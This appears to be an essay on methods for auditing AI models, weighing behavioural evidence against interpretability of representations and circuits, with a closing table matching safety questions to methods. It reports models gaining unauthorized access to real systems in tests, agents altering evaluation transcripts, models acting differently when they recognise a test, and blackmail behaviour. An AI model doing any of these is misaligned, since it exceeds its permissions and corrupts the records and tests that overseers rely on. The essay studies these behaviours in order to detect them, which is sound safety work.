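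The best way to discover unexpected behavior in models is to examine a large amount of what they do. After Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems in several tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. But an earlier search had overlooked a set of transcripts that contained one of the four, and no search of past behavior can find something that hasn't happened yet. Methods that examine a model's internals are better at suggesting unexpected causes of behavior. Nanda considers sparse autoencoders good for this, though simpler methods beat them when researchers already know what they are looking for.

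Behavioral evidence is weakest for models that behave differently when tested. A model may recognize a test, and it may also interfere with the record. Henry reports that METR found that agents had successfully made small alterations to about 7% of the OpenAI transcripts it evaluated. Studying representations is currently the most useful option because it can reveal a model's unspoken awareness of a test and let researchers weaken that awareness. A full account of the model's circuits would be even more useful, but nobody has one.

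Kutasov and colleagues reduced blackmail by changing a model's training data and measuring its behavior, without tracing any circuits. Steering can also suppress a fault quickly, even if nobody knows its cause. Google DeepMind warns that any method that uses a model's internals to improve training has to compete with getting better data. Studying internals helps most when nobody knows which data to change, as when descriptions of Claude's activations led researchers to badly translated training prompts.

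### When AI systems do the research

AI agents can now do much of the work of reverse engineering, which critics often say takes too much labor. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, proposes studying neurons directly and running experiments "at agentic scale". In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of a model's neurons interpretable. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main function, and he reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters.

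He calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job. If he is right, researchers may be able to study a network without first untangling it with a sparse autoencoder. But they would still have to work out what the neurons do together. Jonas and Kording could record every transistor in their chip, but the recordings did not tell them how it carried out instructions.

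A model with a trillion parameters has room for roughly 20 million circuits the size of the curve detector. If 10,000 AI agents could each explain one circuit an hour, they would finish in about twelve weeks. But 20 million circuits form about 200 trillion pairs, and checking every pair for interactions at the same rate would take more than two million years. Most pairs presumably don't interact, so the agents would need a good way to find the ones that do.

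Automation also makes behavioral research easier, as Claude's review of 9.2 million transcripts shows, so it doesn't necessarily favor research on circuits. It makes false discoveries easier too, because an agent that tries thousands of explanations will find some that fit by accident, like the false "carry" variable in Llama. Developers who aren't sure they can trust a model also have to check what it reports about other models. They can do this best when the report includes a prediction they can test with an intervention.

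The complaint that reverse engineering takes too much labor is therefore weaker than it was in May 2025. But even if AI agents produced a complete explanation in an afternoon, it could still be too long for any person to understand.

### Where Anderson's argument helps

Anderson doubted the kind of project that tries to predict everything a model might do from its circuits, but he thought it fruitful to work backward from a known result, as researchers do when they trace a failure to its cause. Google DeepMind makes a similar choice for practical reasons. Its researchers consider interpretability good for producing insights but weak on completeness and precision, so they would rather gather evidence about one suspicious action than try to prove that a model is aligned.

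Anderson's "More Is Different" supports treating behavioral science as a legitimate science that can discover real laws without waiting for a theory of circuits. But it offers no way to decide how many researchers should do behavioral science and how many should do reverse engineering. That depends on how much one more researcher would add to each, and we can't estimate that for AI from Anderson's examples in physics.

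On present evidence, most additional effort should go to studying behavior and representations, with a smaller, longer-term effort on circuits, though the best starting point depends on the question. Behavioral research should not replace the study of models' internals, because the models that most need checking may be the ones whose behavior in tests is least informative.

| Safety question | Start with | Then add |
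|---|---|---|
| How often does the model misbehave in ordinary use? | Behavior in records of real use | Probes that monitor more conversations |
| Did new training improve its conduct? | Behavior in situations unlike the training | Representations, to see what else changed |
| Does it act differently when it recognizes a test? | Representations of being tested | Behavior after weakening them |
| Was a false statement a lie or a mistake? | Behavior under varied prompts | Representations and circuits from that episode |
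| Which steps produce a known fault? | Circuits | Interventions that should remove the fault |
| Does it have a dangerous goal that nobody suspects? | All three | Monitoring after release |

For the last question, any of the three options might uncover such a goal, but none can yet show that a model doesn't have one. Developers who can't rule it out have to limit what the model can do or not release it.
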